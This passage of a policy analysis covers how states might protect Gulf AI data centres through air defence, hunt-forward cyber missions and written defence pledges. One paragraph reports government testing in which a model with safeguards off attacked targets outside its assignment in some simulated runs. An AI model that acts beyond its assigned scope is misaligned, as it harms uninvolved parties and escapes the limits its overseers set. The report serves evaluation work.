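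If the United States still has about 800 Patriot interceptors, the illustrative defence against 20 missiles would use 5 percent of them in one night. The IISS expects the worst-hit American stocks to take three years or more to recover. Cancian and Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, see no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, because the Navy ships that could help are generally too far away. They expect the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions, presumably by sometimes firing one interceptor where they would previously have fired two.

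Saudi Arabia is in a worse position. Analysts estimate that it had used 86 percent of its interceptors by July, when its ceasefire with the Houthis collapsed. In October, Houthi missiles hit Riyadh's international airport on two successive days, killing at least 13 people. Saudi officials said that the kingdom was running low and was moving its batteries around to protect palaces and energy sites, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by i24NEWS (*Saudi Arabia running low on interceptors to defend against Houthi missile strikes*, 2026). Nothing in that report suggests that the batteries were also protecting data centres. A protecting state that sells interceptors to a host in this situation can't assume that any will protect a campus unless the contract requires it.

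Ukraine offers evidence of how missile defence fails when interceptors run out. On August 1, it shot down one of 27 Russian ballistic missiles, according to its president, and in October a source told CNN that it had no Patriot interceptors left (Hindustan Times' *Ukraine out of stock, allies in a queue*).

Production won't relieve the shortage of Patriot missiles soon. Nineteen countries operate Patriot, and the US Army alone ordered almost 2,000 missiles in September 2025, more than three years of output at the current rate. Saudi Arabia's 730 would take the factory over a year even if it made nothing else. Reports differ on who is paying for the expansion, which the Los Angeles Times describes as a $58 billion contract with Saudi Arabia and the Hindustan Times as a Pentagon order of nearly $59 billion. Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?*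 (2026) notes that some European governments are also keeping missiles they may need themselves.

### What other states sent and sold

The UAE had built its own layered defence before the war, with THAAD, Patriot and the South Korean M-SAM II. Binnie describes a minister inspecting launchers of all three at Al Dhafra in 2025. Host countries with fewer layers or more depleted interceptor stocks took help from a wide range of countries.

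| From | To | What |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Middle East | THAAD interceptors from South Korea, possibly launchers too |
| United Kingdom | Kuwait | Rapid Sentry, a short-range system, in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom, France | Saudi Arabia | Warplanes for defensive patrols |
| Pakistan, Turkey | Saudi Arabia | Troops and air-defence crews |
| Greece | Saudi Arabia | A Patriot battery at Yanbu, there since 2021 |
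| Egypt | Saudi Arabia | Troops in a defensive role, which parliament approved in October |
| South Korea | Saudi Arabia | Missile defences worth $3.2 billion, from a deal signed before the war |
| Ukraine | Saudi Arabia | Low-cost drones for shooting down other drones, from a deal signed after July |

Greece's battery in Yanbu, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, is the closest model for guarding a single industrial site. Greece, a middle-sized ally, has kept one unit there for five years, through a war, without joining the campaign against Iran. The United States, by contrast, has sent Saudi Arabia military advisers this autumn but resisted its requests for help pushing the Houthis back.

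Ukraine's contribution is particularly well suited to data centres because drones caused the damage that Amazon has described. Saudi forces have tested the P1-Sun, an interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, and plan to use it against incoming weapons in the final stretch of their flight. The trials went well, according to the consultancy Tactical Report, but the drones were not yet in service in late November. Saudi Arabia is also trying to make its own weapons. The Saudi company SR2 Defense Systems and its American partner Vector are building a drone factory near Riyadh, and SR2 has made interceptors a priority for later products.

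All of these states were helping to defend a country or its bases, and none has announced a deployment specifically for a data centre.

### How air defence could widen a war

Air defence can spread a conflict in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others. It still looks like the least provocative use of soldiers, because crews fire only at weapons already in the air.

#### Crews and radars as targets

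An attacker who wants to reach the campus has a reason to destroy the air defence battery first, which would kill the protecting state's soldiers. The Congressional Research Service repeats allegations that Iran damaged or destroyed several THAAD radars during the 2026 war, and the Revolutionary Guards made a similar claim about Patriot radars in Bahrain. Neither is confirmed. At the end of August, Iran's army said it had sent dozens of drones against American troops and helicopters at Al Minhad Air Base in the UAE, but the Emirati ministry reported dealing with only one drone over its waters that day, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026). Iran clearly wants to be seen attacking American forces in host countries, and the IISS argues that the presence of US bases may be one of Tehran's reasons for striking those countries.

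There is fairly good evidence that American air-defence crews attract attacks, but the evidence is much weaker for other countries' crews, and there is no public report of an attack aimed at the Greek battery in Yanbu. If the aim is to protect a campus without giving Iran an American target, a third country's crew could be the better choice, though its government might be quicker to withdraw it.

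#### Shooting down the wrong aircraft

Air-defence crews have seconds to decide whether a radar track is hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew, and an American F/A-18, according to Military Machine, a military enthusiasts' site. The US Army has since stopped using Patriot's automatic mode, and a soldier now approves each launch. This makes mistakes less likely but leaves less time to intercept a cruise missile.

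A mistaken shot over the Gulf could easily hit a civilian aircraft. In July 1988, an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter over the Strait of Hormuz and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have some of the busiest airports in the region, and a campus between them would put a foreign battery close to their flight paths. If its crew destroyed an airliner, the alliance would suffer more than it would from the loss of a data centre. The protecting state and the host therefore need to agree beforehand who controls the airspace and who authorises fire.

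#### Pressure to attack the launch sites

When interceptors run short, destroying missiles on the ground becomes more attractive. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, bombing launchers that would have fired 20 missiles saves 40 interceptors. The US joint manual advises commanders to recommend such attacks if they cannot cover an asset adequately, so a shortage alone can push a defensive deployment towards offence.

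In July 2026, the United States struck more than 140 targets in Iran, including missile and drone sites, after an attack on a container ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran then fired missiles and drones at several Gulf states, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Bilad (2026). The Lebanese site Lebanon24 (2026) reported sirens in Bahrain and orders to stay indoors in Qatar on the same day. This is good evidence that attacking launch sites can lead to attacks on host countries. Washington gave the attack on the ship as its reason, so these events do not show that a shortage of interceptors caused the American strikes. A government can guard against the pressure to strike launch sites when interceptors run short by deciding in peacetime that its crews at the campus have no authority to request strikes on another country's territory.

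#### Interceptors taken from other regions

The risk with the strongest evidence is that defending a Gulf campus would leave fewer interceptors for other places. The protecting state can't use those interceptors elsewhere, and the war has already drawn missiles away from Asia and Europe. General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in South Korea, told senators on April 21 that the THAAD systems were staying there but that some of their interceptors were leaving. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, reports that six THAAD launchers also went to the Middle East in March and came back in June. The two accounts conflict on the launchers, but in both the United States weakened a defence against North Korea to fight Iran.

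Interceptors meant for Ukraine also went to American forces and Gulf allies. Cancian and Park see a near- to medium-term risk to American readiness for a war with China in the western Pacific. It is much harder to establish whether the shortage has made China or North Korea bolder, and neither has attacked during it.

A protecting state can limit the drain on its interceptor stocks by deciding before a crisis how many to reserve for a campus and who may release more. It should probably keep the number secret. If Iran knew that a site had 40 interceptors and that the crew fired two at each missile, it would know that the site would have none left for the twenty-first.

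## Standing cyber protection from another state

An attacker can also disable a data centre by breaking into the computers that run its chillers, substation or customer accounts. In December 2015, Russian hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. Interceptors cannot stop such attacks, but a protecting state can offer other help.

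| Kind of help | What it needs | What it can and cannot stop | How it could widen a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat intelligence | Spy agencies, analysts, a secure channel | Helps defenders block known tools; little use against new ones | Slight, unless it reveals that the protector is inside the attacker's networks |
| Monitoring | Sensors on the network, analysts day and night | Catches many intruders early; may miss one using a stolen password | The protector sees the host's traffic, which looks like spying |
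| Invited hunt team | About ten specialists for about three months | Finds hidden intruders on one or two networks | The attacker may take the team for an advance party |
| Incident response | Engineers on call, clean backups, spare equipment | Shortens an outage; prevents nothing | Slight |
| Disrupting the attacker's own networks | Offensive hackers with access prepared in advance | Can delay an attack; the attacker can rebuild | The largest risk, because it means operating inside a rival's systems |

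A warning can go to many partners at once, unlike an interceptor, which can be fired only once. The scarce resource in cyber protection is people. Rudd (2026), who leads the US military's Cyber Command, told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that its teams met readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

The different kinds of help reinforce each other. After the discovery in December 2020 that Russian spies had tampered with software from the American company SolarWinds, the US civilian cyber agency gave Cyber Command a copy of a server that the intruders had used. Analysts used it to work out what else the intruders probably had, then searched for it on a European partner's networks. They found several pieces of malware, according to Seto (瀬戸), in *米国サイバー軍の「ハントフォワード作戦（Hunt Forward Operations）」（2018年～2025年）*, a study from Japan's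 defence research institute. U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101* counts eight files from that mission, which it attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Publishing the files let security companies write detection rules for everyone.

### A hunt forward operation, step by step

Cyber Command sends teams to search partners' networks in what it calls hunt forward operations. Its Cyber National Mission Force runs these missions. The force has 39 teams and about 2,000 people, according to SC Media's *Importance of US hunt forward operations emphasized*.

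A mission starts when a government asks for one. Cyber Command queues the requests and reorders them by threat. It moved up a mission to Lithuania after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to The Record's *Cyber Command sent a 'hunt forward' team to help Lithuania*. Seto finds that the United States also considers what it can learn, and has generally chosen places where Russian, Chinese, Iranian or North Korean hackers are active. A Gulf host would easily meet these criteria.

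Diplomats and lawyers then negotiate which networks the team may search and how. This usually takes months. A few people may visit first to survey the site.

The team is small. American specifications for its equipment are written for a crew of at least nine, including host analysts, who examine individual computers, and network analysts, who examine the traffic between them. Team members fly on commercial airlines with their servers in hand luggage. The specifications also require equipment that runs on any country's electricity supply and contains no export-controlled parts, so that the team can leave it behind.

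On arrival, the team works with the host's staff to place sensors, map the network and record normal activity. They then assume that an intruder is already inside and has avoided the alarms, perhaps by using the network's own legitimate tools. They guess how such an intruder would behave and check the guess against the data. A threat-hunting manual by the Latvian and Canadian militaries suggests looking first for ways an intruder could stay in after a restart, then for the point of entry, movement between machines and stolen data leaving the network.

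When the Americans find an intruder, they give the evidence to the host's staff, who remove the intruder. The team needs the host's permission to take its findings home, according to Cyber National Mission Force's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023). It leaves after about three months, usually without publicity. By October 2025, Washington had named only nine of roughly 30 host countries, none in the Middle East, though officials have acknowledged working in the region. Rudd says his command has helped strengthen the cyber defences of Israel and other partners there.

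Cyber Command ran five of these missions in 2018, 22 in 2023 and more than two dozen in 2025. Since 2018 it has run over 100, in more than 30 countries. Each covers few networks. By late 2023 the command had completed 55 missions on just over 75 networks, according to SecurityWeek, an average of fewer than one and a half per mission.

The missions are cheap. Cyber Command requested an extra $15.1 million for 2024 to support up to 22 a year, or less than $700,000 each, about a sixth of the price of one PAC-3 interceptor. Salaries probably come from another budget, which would make the true cost higher.

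A three-month mission isn't standing protection. Two dozen such missions a year keep about six teams abroad at a time. Keeping a team at one campus all year would take four missions, a sixth of the 2025 total, and around 30 people if teams followed the same three-for-one rotation as an air-defence battery. A protecting state can more realistically promise one hunt a year, remote analysis in between, and a team on short notice in a crisis.

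### When the network belongs to a company

A government can invite a foreign hunt team onto its own networks, but it can't always do so for a network run by a company like Amazon or Microsoft, which decides who gets in and has promised customers in other countries to keep their data private. Hunt teams have worked on privately run networks before. Seto concludes that the Ukraine mission covered both government systems and commercial infrastructure, and a joint American-Canadian mission in Latvia in 2023 concentrated on critical infrastructure. There is no public record of a hunt mission inside a large cloud provider's data centre.

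A hunt team would probably add little inside a global cloud company's network, because the company's own large security staff know their systems far better than nine visitors could after three months. The weaker networks are those of the utility that feeds the data centre's substation, the contractor that maintains its chillers and the local telecoms company. In The Record's *Ukraine says joint mission with US derailed Moscow’s cyberattacks*, Illia Vitiuk, then head of cyber security at Ukraine's security service, described an attack of this kind. Russian hackers tried to hide malware in a software update from a company that supplies monitoring equipment to water and gas utilities. He said they could have cut off both water and gas if the update had gone out. A host that wants to protect an AI campus should therefore offer the hunt team access to the utility's network before the operator's.

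The most useful thing a state can offer an operator is secret intelligence about who is planning an attack. More than a hundred companies already exchange information with US Cyber Command through a voluntary programme called Under Advisement. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also lets companies monitor their own networks, share signs of an attack with the government and defend their own systems, as Lawfare explains. Its original term ended in September 2025 and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, so a long agreement shouldn't depend on it.

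The host may worry that the protecting state will also collect intelligence on it. Rudd calls Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act one of his command's main sources of intelligence on cyber threats. Section 702 lets American agencies compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. An Emirati ministry that rents servers from an American company could reasonably ask whether the agency protecting the data center also reads the ministry's data.

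The 2015 act does not allow companies to touch the attacker's own machines, so disrupting them is left to states. A state that has suffered an unlawful cyber operation may respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise break its obligations to the attacker. Whether an ally may do this on the victim's behalf is disputed. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law*, finds growing support for the idea but not enough evidence that it is already a right. Delerue examined eleven national positions and found that only six countries (Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland) clearly back some form of it. If hackers shut down a Gulf campus, the victim would probably be the host state, as with a drone strike. The United States might then struggle to justify countermeasures unless it could show that the attack had also breached an obligation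 owed to it.

### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

George Dubynski, a deputy minister in Ukraine's digital ministry, noticed in late October 2021 that the Russian hackers he followed were changing their nicknames and leaving their usual chat rooms. He flew to Washington to ask for help. The two sides agreed on the scope of a mission within 30 days, and a team of ten led by a Marine Corps major was in Kyiv in early December. The team had come partly to survey the site, but the major reported back that they would stay.

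The team grew to 39 people, according to Vergun's *Partnering With Ukraine on Cybersecurity Paid Off, Leaders Say*, though the force's commander later said it was 43 (Insurance Journal's *U.S. Deploys More Cyber Forces Abroad to Help Fight Hackers* (2023)). It was the largest hunt team the command had sent. In mid-January, Russia began its destructive attacks. One program looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it was built only to destroy data, and the analysts found no way to reverse the damage.

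Dubynski recalled that the hunters found about 90 samples of malware. His figure may be unreliable, because Cyber Command gives "more than 90" as the number of samples it has published from all its missions worldwide. Vitiuk said some Russian attacks succeeded, but many failed because the malware the attackers had planted was no longer there.

The team left a few days before the invasion of February 24, 2022, but kept helping from abroad by analysing data and advising on the defence of critical networks, according to Cyber National Mission Force's *Before the Invasion* (2022). In the Gulf, too, a protecting state would be most likely to evacuate its specialists when a campus was in the most danger. An agreement therefore needs a tested remote connection. Its terms also need to be settled in peacetime, because a Gulf state may not get the 30 days that Ukraine had to negotiate, given that Amazon's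 buildings were burning a day after the Iran war began.

It is hard to say how much the mission achieved. Ukraine had been strengthening its networks for years, with more than $40 million from the American aid agency USAID since 2017, according to The Cipher Brief's *Equipping U.S. Partners in Cyberspace is a Must*. Russia may also have spared some systems because it expected to be running them within days. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, called the American presence a contributing factor but declined to call it the key one (C4ISRNET's *Advance work in Ukraine blunted Russian cyber advantage, US says* (2022)). Wilson Center's *What America Learned from Cyber War in Ukraine* also finds the effect of prewar American help unclear. Seto writes that the command has used these missions to win support for its wider strategy, and that their fame after Ukraine is something of a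 success myth. Most of the public evidence about the missions comes from the people who ran them.

Russia's most effective attack that day hit a privately run foreign network that the hunt had not covered. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of Viasat, an American company whose service Ukraine's army used. The damage spread to Germany, where a manufacturer lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines that it monitored.

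### Albania, 2022

On July 15, 2022, Albania's government websites and online services went down. Hackers working for Iran had been inside the government's network for about 14 months, according to American investigators, before they encrypted some files and wiped others. Like the Gulf states in 2026, Albania was attacked because of foreigners it hosted, in this case the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group that had planned a conference there that month.

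On September 7, Prime Minister Edi Rama cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Within days, the same hackers attacked the computers that Albania's border police use.

Rama later told Politico that he had considered invoking Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, but decided against it. He had a real case, because NATO had said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger the clause, and Iran had disabled an ally's public administration. But nobody had died, the services were coming back, and every ally would have had to agree. Rama said he respected his allies too much to tell them what to do. If he had asked and some had refused, Iran would have learned roughly how much it could do to a NATO member without a collective response, which would have been worse for Albania than not asking.

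NATO members issued a joint condemnation instead. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, and sent FBI investigators. Microsoft engineers worked on the recovery. Cyber Command sent about two dozen people after the September attack, and they returned home before the end of the year, according to The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania*. They searched only the networks Albania chose.

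All of this repaired damage and taught Albania a lot, but it did not stop Iran from trying again. The same group claimed an attack on Albania's parliament in December 2023. The Cipher Brief's *Iranian Backed Attacks on Albania Highlights Need for Cyber Capacity* argued that allies should combine help for the victim with penalties heavy enough to matter to the attacker. The sanctions were a weak penalty because Washington had already sanctioned much of the Iranian state.

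### What NATO and the EU offer

European governments have built schemes that could make this sort of help routine. The schemes differ mainly in who does the work and who may ask for it.

| Scheme | Who does the work | Who may ask |
|---|---|---|
| NATO rapid reaction teams | NATO's own specialists, whose main job is NATO's networks | Allies, with the approval of NATO's governing council |
| NATO Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, launched in 2023 | Experts that allies volunteer, mostly working remotely | Allies |
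| EU Cyber Rapid Response Teams, led by Lithuania | Eight to twelve experts from several member states | EU members and institutions, and some partners |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created by a 2025 law | Private security companies under contract in advance | EU members and institutions, and countries associated with the EU's Digital Europe Programme whose agreements allow it |

The EU reserve suits data centres best because its responders are companies used to working on other companies' networks, and EU law already classes cloud and data-centre providers as critical. But it has only about €36 million for its first three years. NATO's schemes depend more on what each ally volunteers, but NATO can connect a cyberattack to its members' military plans. In 2024 its leaders agreed to set up a cyber defence centre at its military headquarters in Belgium. A campus in Norway, which belongs to NATO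 and takes part in the Digital Europe Programme, could in principle draw on both.

A campus in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can draw on neither. The UAE and Bahrain belong to a NATO partnership, the Istanbul Cooperation Initiative, which provides training and consultation but no right to emergency help. Gulf hosts therefore have to rely on bilateral agreements, mostly with the United States. Britain could add a little. Its defence ministry has run some hunt missions, but a shortage of experienced people has limited them, according to RUSI's *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning*.

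### Faster attacks and the staff to meet them

AI models are making cyberattacks easier. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of task leading models complete 80 percent of the time doubles about every 4.2 months. If that pace lasted a year, the length would grow about sevenfold. In September the institute reported testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The simulation had no alert defenders, so these figures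 don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a real campus.

They do suggest that a defence staffed only during office hours will be too slow, because software can try to break into many suppliers at once, at any hour. Staffing one analyst's seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours and loses a fifth of them to leave and training covers 32, so each seat needs more than five people. A modest watch of four seats needs 21 people, over twice the size of a hunt team. Most operators of large data centres already have such a watch, but many of their local suppliers don't, and a protecting state could pay for one that those suppliers share.

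Automated defences can react faster than any analyst, and Rudd's command is investing in AI to detect and respond to threats more quickly. Cutting a suspicious office computer off the network causes little disruption, but mistakenly cutting off a data centre's cooling controller could stop the whole campus. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which machines the software may isolate without human approval.

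### Whether cyber protection escalates

The American approach rests on persistent engagement, a theory that Cyber Command adopted in 2018 and that Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett have developed most fully. They argue that states hack one another continually at a level below war and that waiting for an attack and then threatening to punish it doesn't work, so a state should keep operating on its own, its partners' and its rivals' networks. Each hunt exposes tools that took the attacker time and money to build, defenders everywhere block them, and the attacker has to spend more to achieve less. The theory also holds that this constant contact stays fairly safe, because rivals develop an unspoken understanding of what is tolerable and have reasons to keep to it.

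Research on crises mostly supports the claim about safety. Jacquelyn Schneider studied strategic wargames held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, in which senior officers and policy experts handled invented crises, with scenarios and opponents that changed from year to year. In five of the six years, players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional fighting had begun, and they never answered a cyberattack with conventional or nuclear weapons. However, they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert when they feared for their networks.

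For *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider told American respondents about an attack on the United States, varying its means but not its effects. People were less willing to retaliate by force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack that did comparable damage. A president who wanted to show restraint would therefore probably have more public support after hackers stopped a data centre than after a missile strike.

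Real-world events look similar. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared 1,841 cyberattacks with 26,289 military actions in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 and found that the cyberattacks had no clear effect on the fighting. The dispute between Iran and Albania went no further than hacking and a break in diplomatic relations.

The wargame players and survey respondents in these studies were mostly Americans, and the results can't show how Iranian commanders would react. Governments also tend to choose hacking when they want to avoid a war, so the record of hacks that didn't lead to war partly reflects that choice. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that cyber operations ease tension between rivals in otherwise calm periods but could raise it in an acute crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike. Since March 2026 the Gulf has been much closer to an acute crisis.

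Schneider and colleagues later ran a cyber and nuclear wargame with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Fear for their own networks did not push players into early nuclear use. The larger risk came from players who had secret access to the enemy's systems and trusted it too much, which encouraged them to attack the enemy's forces more aggressively. Disrupting attackers depends on the same kind of access.

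The argument against a standing presence rests on the similarity between defensive and offensive access, a problem Ben Buchanan called the cybersecurity dilemma. When a state breaks into a rival's network to learn what attacks are coming, the rival can't tell whether the intruder means to spy or do damage. A hunt team is much less threatening because it stays on friendly networks, but it still gathers intelligence on the rival's hackers. A Cyber Command officer quoted in GovCIO's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America* said that the whole point was to learn something on another country's network and bring it home.

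US Cyber Command attacks as well as defends. In 2022 Nakasone confirmed that the United States had run both offensive and defensive cyber operations in support of Ukraine, as MSSP Alert's *U.S. Cyber Command Year in Review 2022 Shows Major Steps* reports. Days later, Russia's foreign ministry accused Washington and Kyiv of jointly attacking Russian infrastructure and threatened to retaliate (Elgan (2022)). No one has publicly tied any later retaliation against the United States to this dispute, which supports the more optimistic view of the escalation risk. In the Iran war, Cyber Command went further and disrupted Iranian communications and sensors to help the bombing campaign, according to TechNadu's *Iranian Communications and Sensors Disrupted by US Cyber Command*. If Iranian officers discovered a Cyber Command team in Abu Dhabi, they would have little reason to believe it was there only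 to defend.

The RUSI article proposes that Britain place planners of offensive operations in its hunt teams, so that each hunt doubles as reconnaissance. It also discusses using equipment that hunters find in a partner's country to reach the attacker. The article acknowledges that a host's consent to a hunt does not cover this, and calls for written terms on what a team may do with what it learns. A Gulf host has even more reason than a European one to want those terms. If American hackers reached Iran through a server in the UAE, Iran would have a better excuse for treating the UAE as a party to the attack, and possibly for treating the building that housed the server as a military objective. The host can refuse any use of its networks for operations elsewhere, insist on keeping its own logs of what the team does, and ask for a team whose members have no offensive duties. Promises about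 a team's conduct or duties are hard to verify, but the logs would at least record what the team did on the host's own network.

Effective cyber protection could also push an attacker towards other weapons. Seto describes the researcher JD Work's view that steady disruption should leave an enemy unable to reach its goals by hacking alone and force it to consider costlier and riskier military options. Work sees this as the purpose, because it narrows the enemy's choices. Iran sent drones at Amazon without first running out of hacking options. A state that offers only cyber protection to a site within range of drones may therefore block the attacks least likely to start a war and leave the site open to those most likely to.

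## Writing a pledge of military response

Cyber teams cannot stop drones, and air-defence crews can run out of interceptors, so a protecting state can also try to deter attacks by promising to respond with force. The drafters must decide what the promise covers, which event triggers it, what the protecting state will then do (consult, assist or fight), and how binding the text is.

### Existing pledges side by side

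For three of the six pledges below, the governments have published only a summary or a single operative sentence.

| Pledge | What it covers | Trigger | Promised response | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 (1949) | Members' territory in Europe and North America, and their forces in the area | Armed attack | Each ally assists with the action it thinks necessary | Ratified treaty |
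| US-Bahrain agreement (2023) | Sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity | External aggression, or the threat of it | An immediate meeting, then whatever the parties decide | Binding agreement without a Senate vote |
| US executive order on Qatar (2025) | Territory, sovereignty and critical infrastructure | Armed attack | "All lawful and appropriate measures", military if necessary | Any president can revoke it |
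| US-Saudi defence agreement (2025) | Text not public | Text not public | Cooperation; no duty to fight in the official summary | Unclear |
| Saudi-Pakistani pact (2025) | Both states | Any aggression | The two treat it as aggression against both | Signed, full text not public |
| Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani pact (2026) | All three states | Any armed attack | The three treat it as an attack on all | Signed, full text not public |

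NATO's Article 5 requires allies to help a member that suffers an armed attack, but each ally chooses how and need not use force. American senators insisted on that freedom in 1949 to keep decisions about war with Congress. The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when NATO sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies and ships to the eastern Mediterranean. The treaty also covers only a defined area, which includes any data centre in Norway, whoever owns it, but not an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi. Cyberattacks can count as armed attacks, but Albania considered invoking the article after Iran's hack in 2022 and decided not to.

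The US-Bahrain agreement, usually called C-SIPA, appears in full in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2026), published after Britain joined. It requires all the parties to "immediately meet at the most senior levels" to decide on a response if any of them faces external aggression or the threat of it. Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute says many people call this provision "Article 4.5" because it goes further than NATO's duty to consult under Article 4 but stops short of Article 5. Since a threat is enough, Bahrain could have called a meeting when Iran set its deadline for American companies on March 31.

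American officials described C-SIPA as a legally binding agreement that fell short of a treaty and so needed no ratification, according to AGSIW's *Bahrain Sets the Pace for Enhanced Gulf Security Cooperation*. But after five years, any party may withdraw on six months' notice. The parties cannot take a dispute about its meaning to court, and all cooperation depends on available funds.

The American order on Qatar has the widest coverage of the fully public texts. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha. *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025) declares that the United States will regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. The order names no attacker, so an Israeli strike could trigger it as well as an Iranian one.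 It also doesn't define critical infrastructure. American agencies normally include information technology in that term, so a large data centre would probably qualify, but this hasn't been settled.

The order also directs the Secretary of War to maintain joint contingency planning with Qatar. This may matter more in a crisis than the public promise, because planners can agree in advance who contacts whom and which forces could move. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but notes that the next president could easily reverse it. AP's *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar* (2025) reported at the time that the order's weight was unclear.

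Less is known about the Saudi agreements. Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed a Strategic Defense Agreement in November 2025. In its summary, the White House mentioned Saudi payments towards American costs and easier access for American arms companies, but did not mention any duty to defend the kingdom. Two months earlier, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had agreed that aggression against one would count as aggression against both, according to the joint statement in Dawn.

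Turkey joined Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in a new pact on August 7, 2026, and the trigger changed from aggression to "any armed attack", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Pakistan ink joint defense agreement* (2026). In international law, "armed attack" is narrower than aggression, which can include a naval blockade. The drafters may have changed the term deliberately, or they may simply have copied NATO. Quwa's *Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye Sign the Makkah Joint Defence Agreement* notes that the duration, geographic scope and response procedures remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Turkey has promised to fight or only to treat an attack as its own concern and then decide what to do.

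### What the UAE has in writing

The United States has published no promise to respond to an attack on the UAE. The UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation* lists a 1994 defence cooperation agreement, updated in 2019, that provides for joint exercises, storage of American equipment in the country and transfers of advanced weapons. The United States designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024. In May 2025 the two defence ministries signed a letter of intent. Their joint statement, quoted in The National's *UAE Defence Ministry signs military partnership with US* (2025), promised a "structured road map" for cooperation, readiness and interoperability.

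American officials have gone further in speech. During a visit to Abu Dhabi in 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio "reaffirmed the US commitment to the security of the Emirates", his spokesman said, according to Aaj TV's *Rubio commits to UAE security, discusses Iran-US deal with Emirati leader*. That statement includes no trigger for a response and no promised action. The two governments may also have a secret understanding, but it can deter Iran only if Iran learns of it.

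French and Emirati ministers concluded a strategic defence partnership on October 20, 2026, with both countries' presidents present, according to WAM's *Presidentes dos Emirados e da França acompanham formalização de parceria estratégica* (2026). The announcement mentions arms-industry cooperation but no duty to respond to an attack.

The UAE and Qatar have also signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative on AI supply chains that had ten signatories before the war, by CSIS's count. The declaration doesn't promise military defence, so a host can't invoke it after a missile strike, though it can cite its signature as evidence that Washington values its data centres. When the State Department speaks of protecting critical infrastructure under the initiative, it means keeping rivals from gaining access to that infrastructure or control over it.

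Gulf governments may have hoped that the investments themselves would serve as a pledge. A Semafor article, published as American forces gathered before the war, quoted Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies". It described the idea as untested and suggested that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had won their agreements by lobbying rather than by promising investment. Iran struck Amazon soon afterwards, in March, so the presence of American companies did not deter it.

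### How the pledges worked in 2026

Bahrain used its agreement within days. On March 5, its national security adviser consulted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, and Britain's chief of the defence staff, according to the Kingdom of Bahrain (2026). The three reaffirmed their commitment to collective deterrence, but Bahrain's statement announced no new forces. Less than four weeks later, Iran attacked the Bahraini site that housed Amazon equipment.

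Freddie Russell, who runs a British group that promotes the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states, argues in *CSIPA is more than a piece of paper* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) that the meeting was exactly the kind of rapid coordination the drafters intended. The procedure did work, but it is much harder to say whether it changed anything, because the United States was already fighting Iran and Cooper was already commanding the campaign.

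Iran also attacked Qatar, despite Trump's executive order making it American policy to guarantee the country's security. No other Gulf state had such an order, but there is no public sign that Washington treated the attacks on Qatar differently from those on its neighbours. By September, Qatari and Emirati officials were saying that American protection was no longer enough, according to Euronews' *Qatar and UAE say Gulf cannot rely on US alone* (2026). Tom Barrack, Trump's envoy for Syria and Iraq, told a conference in Doha the next month that Gulf countries now had to take charge of their own security. He added that the United States was not leaving but no longer guaranteed the world's security, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Moyen-Orient : l'envoyé de Trump appelle les pays du Golfe à assurer eux-mêmes* (2026).

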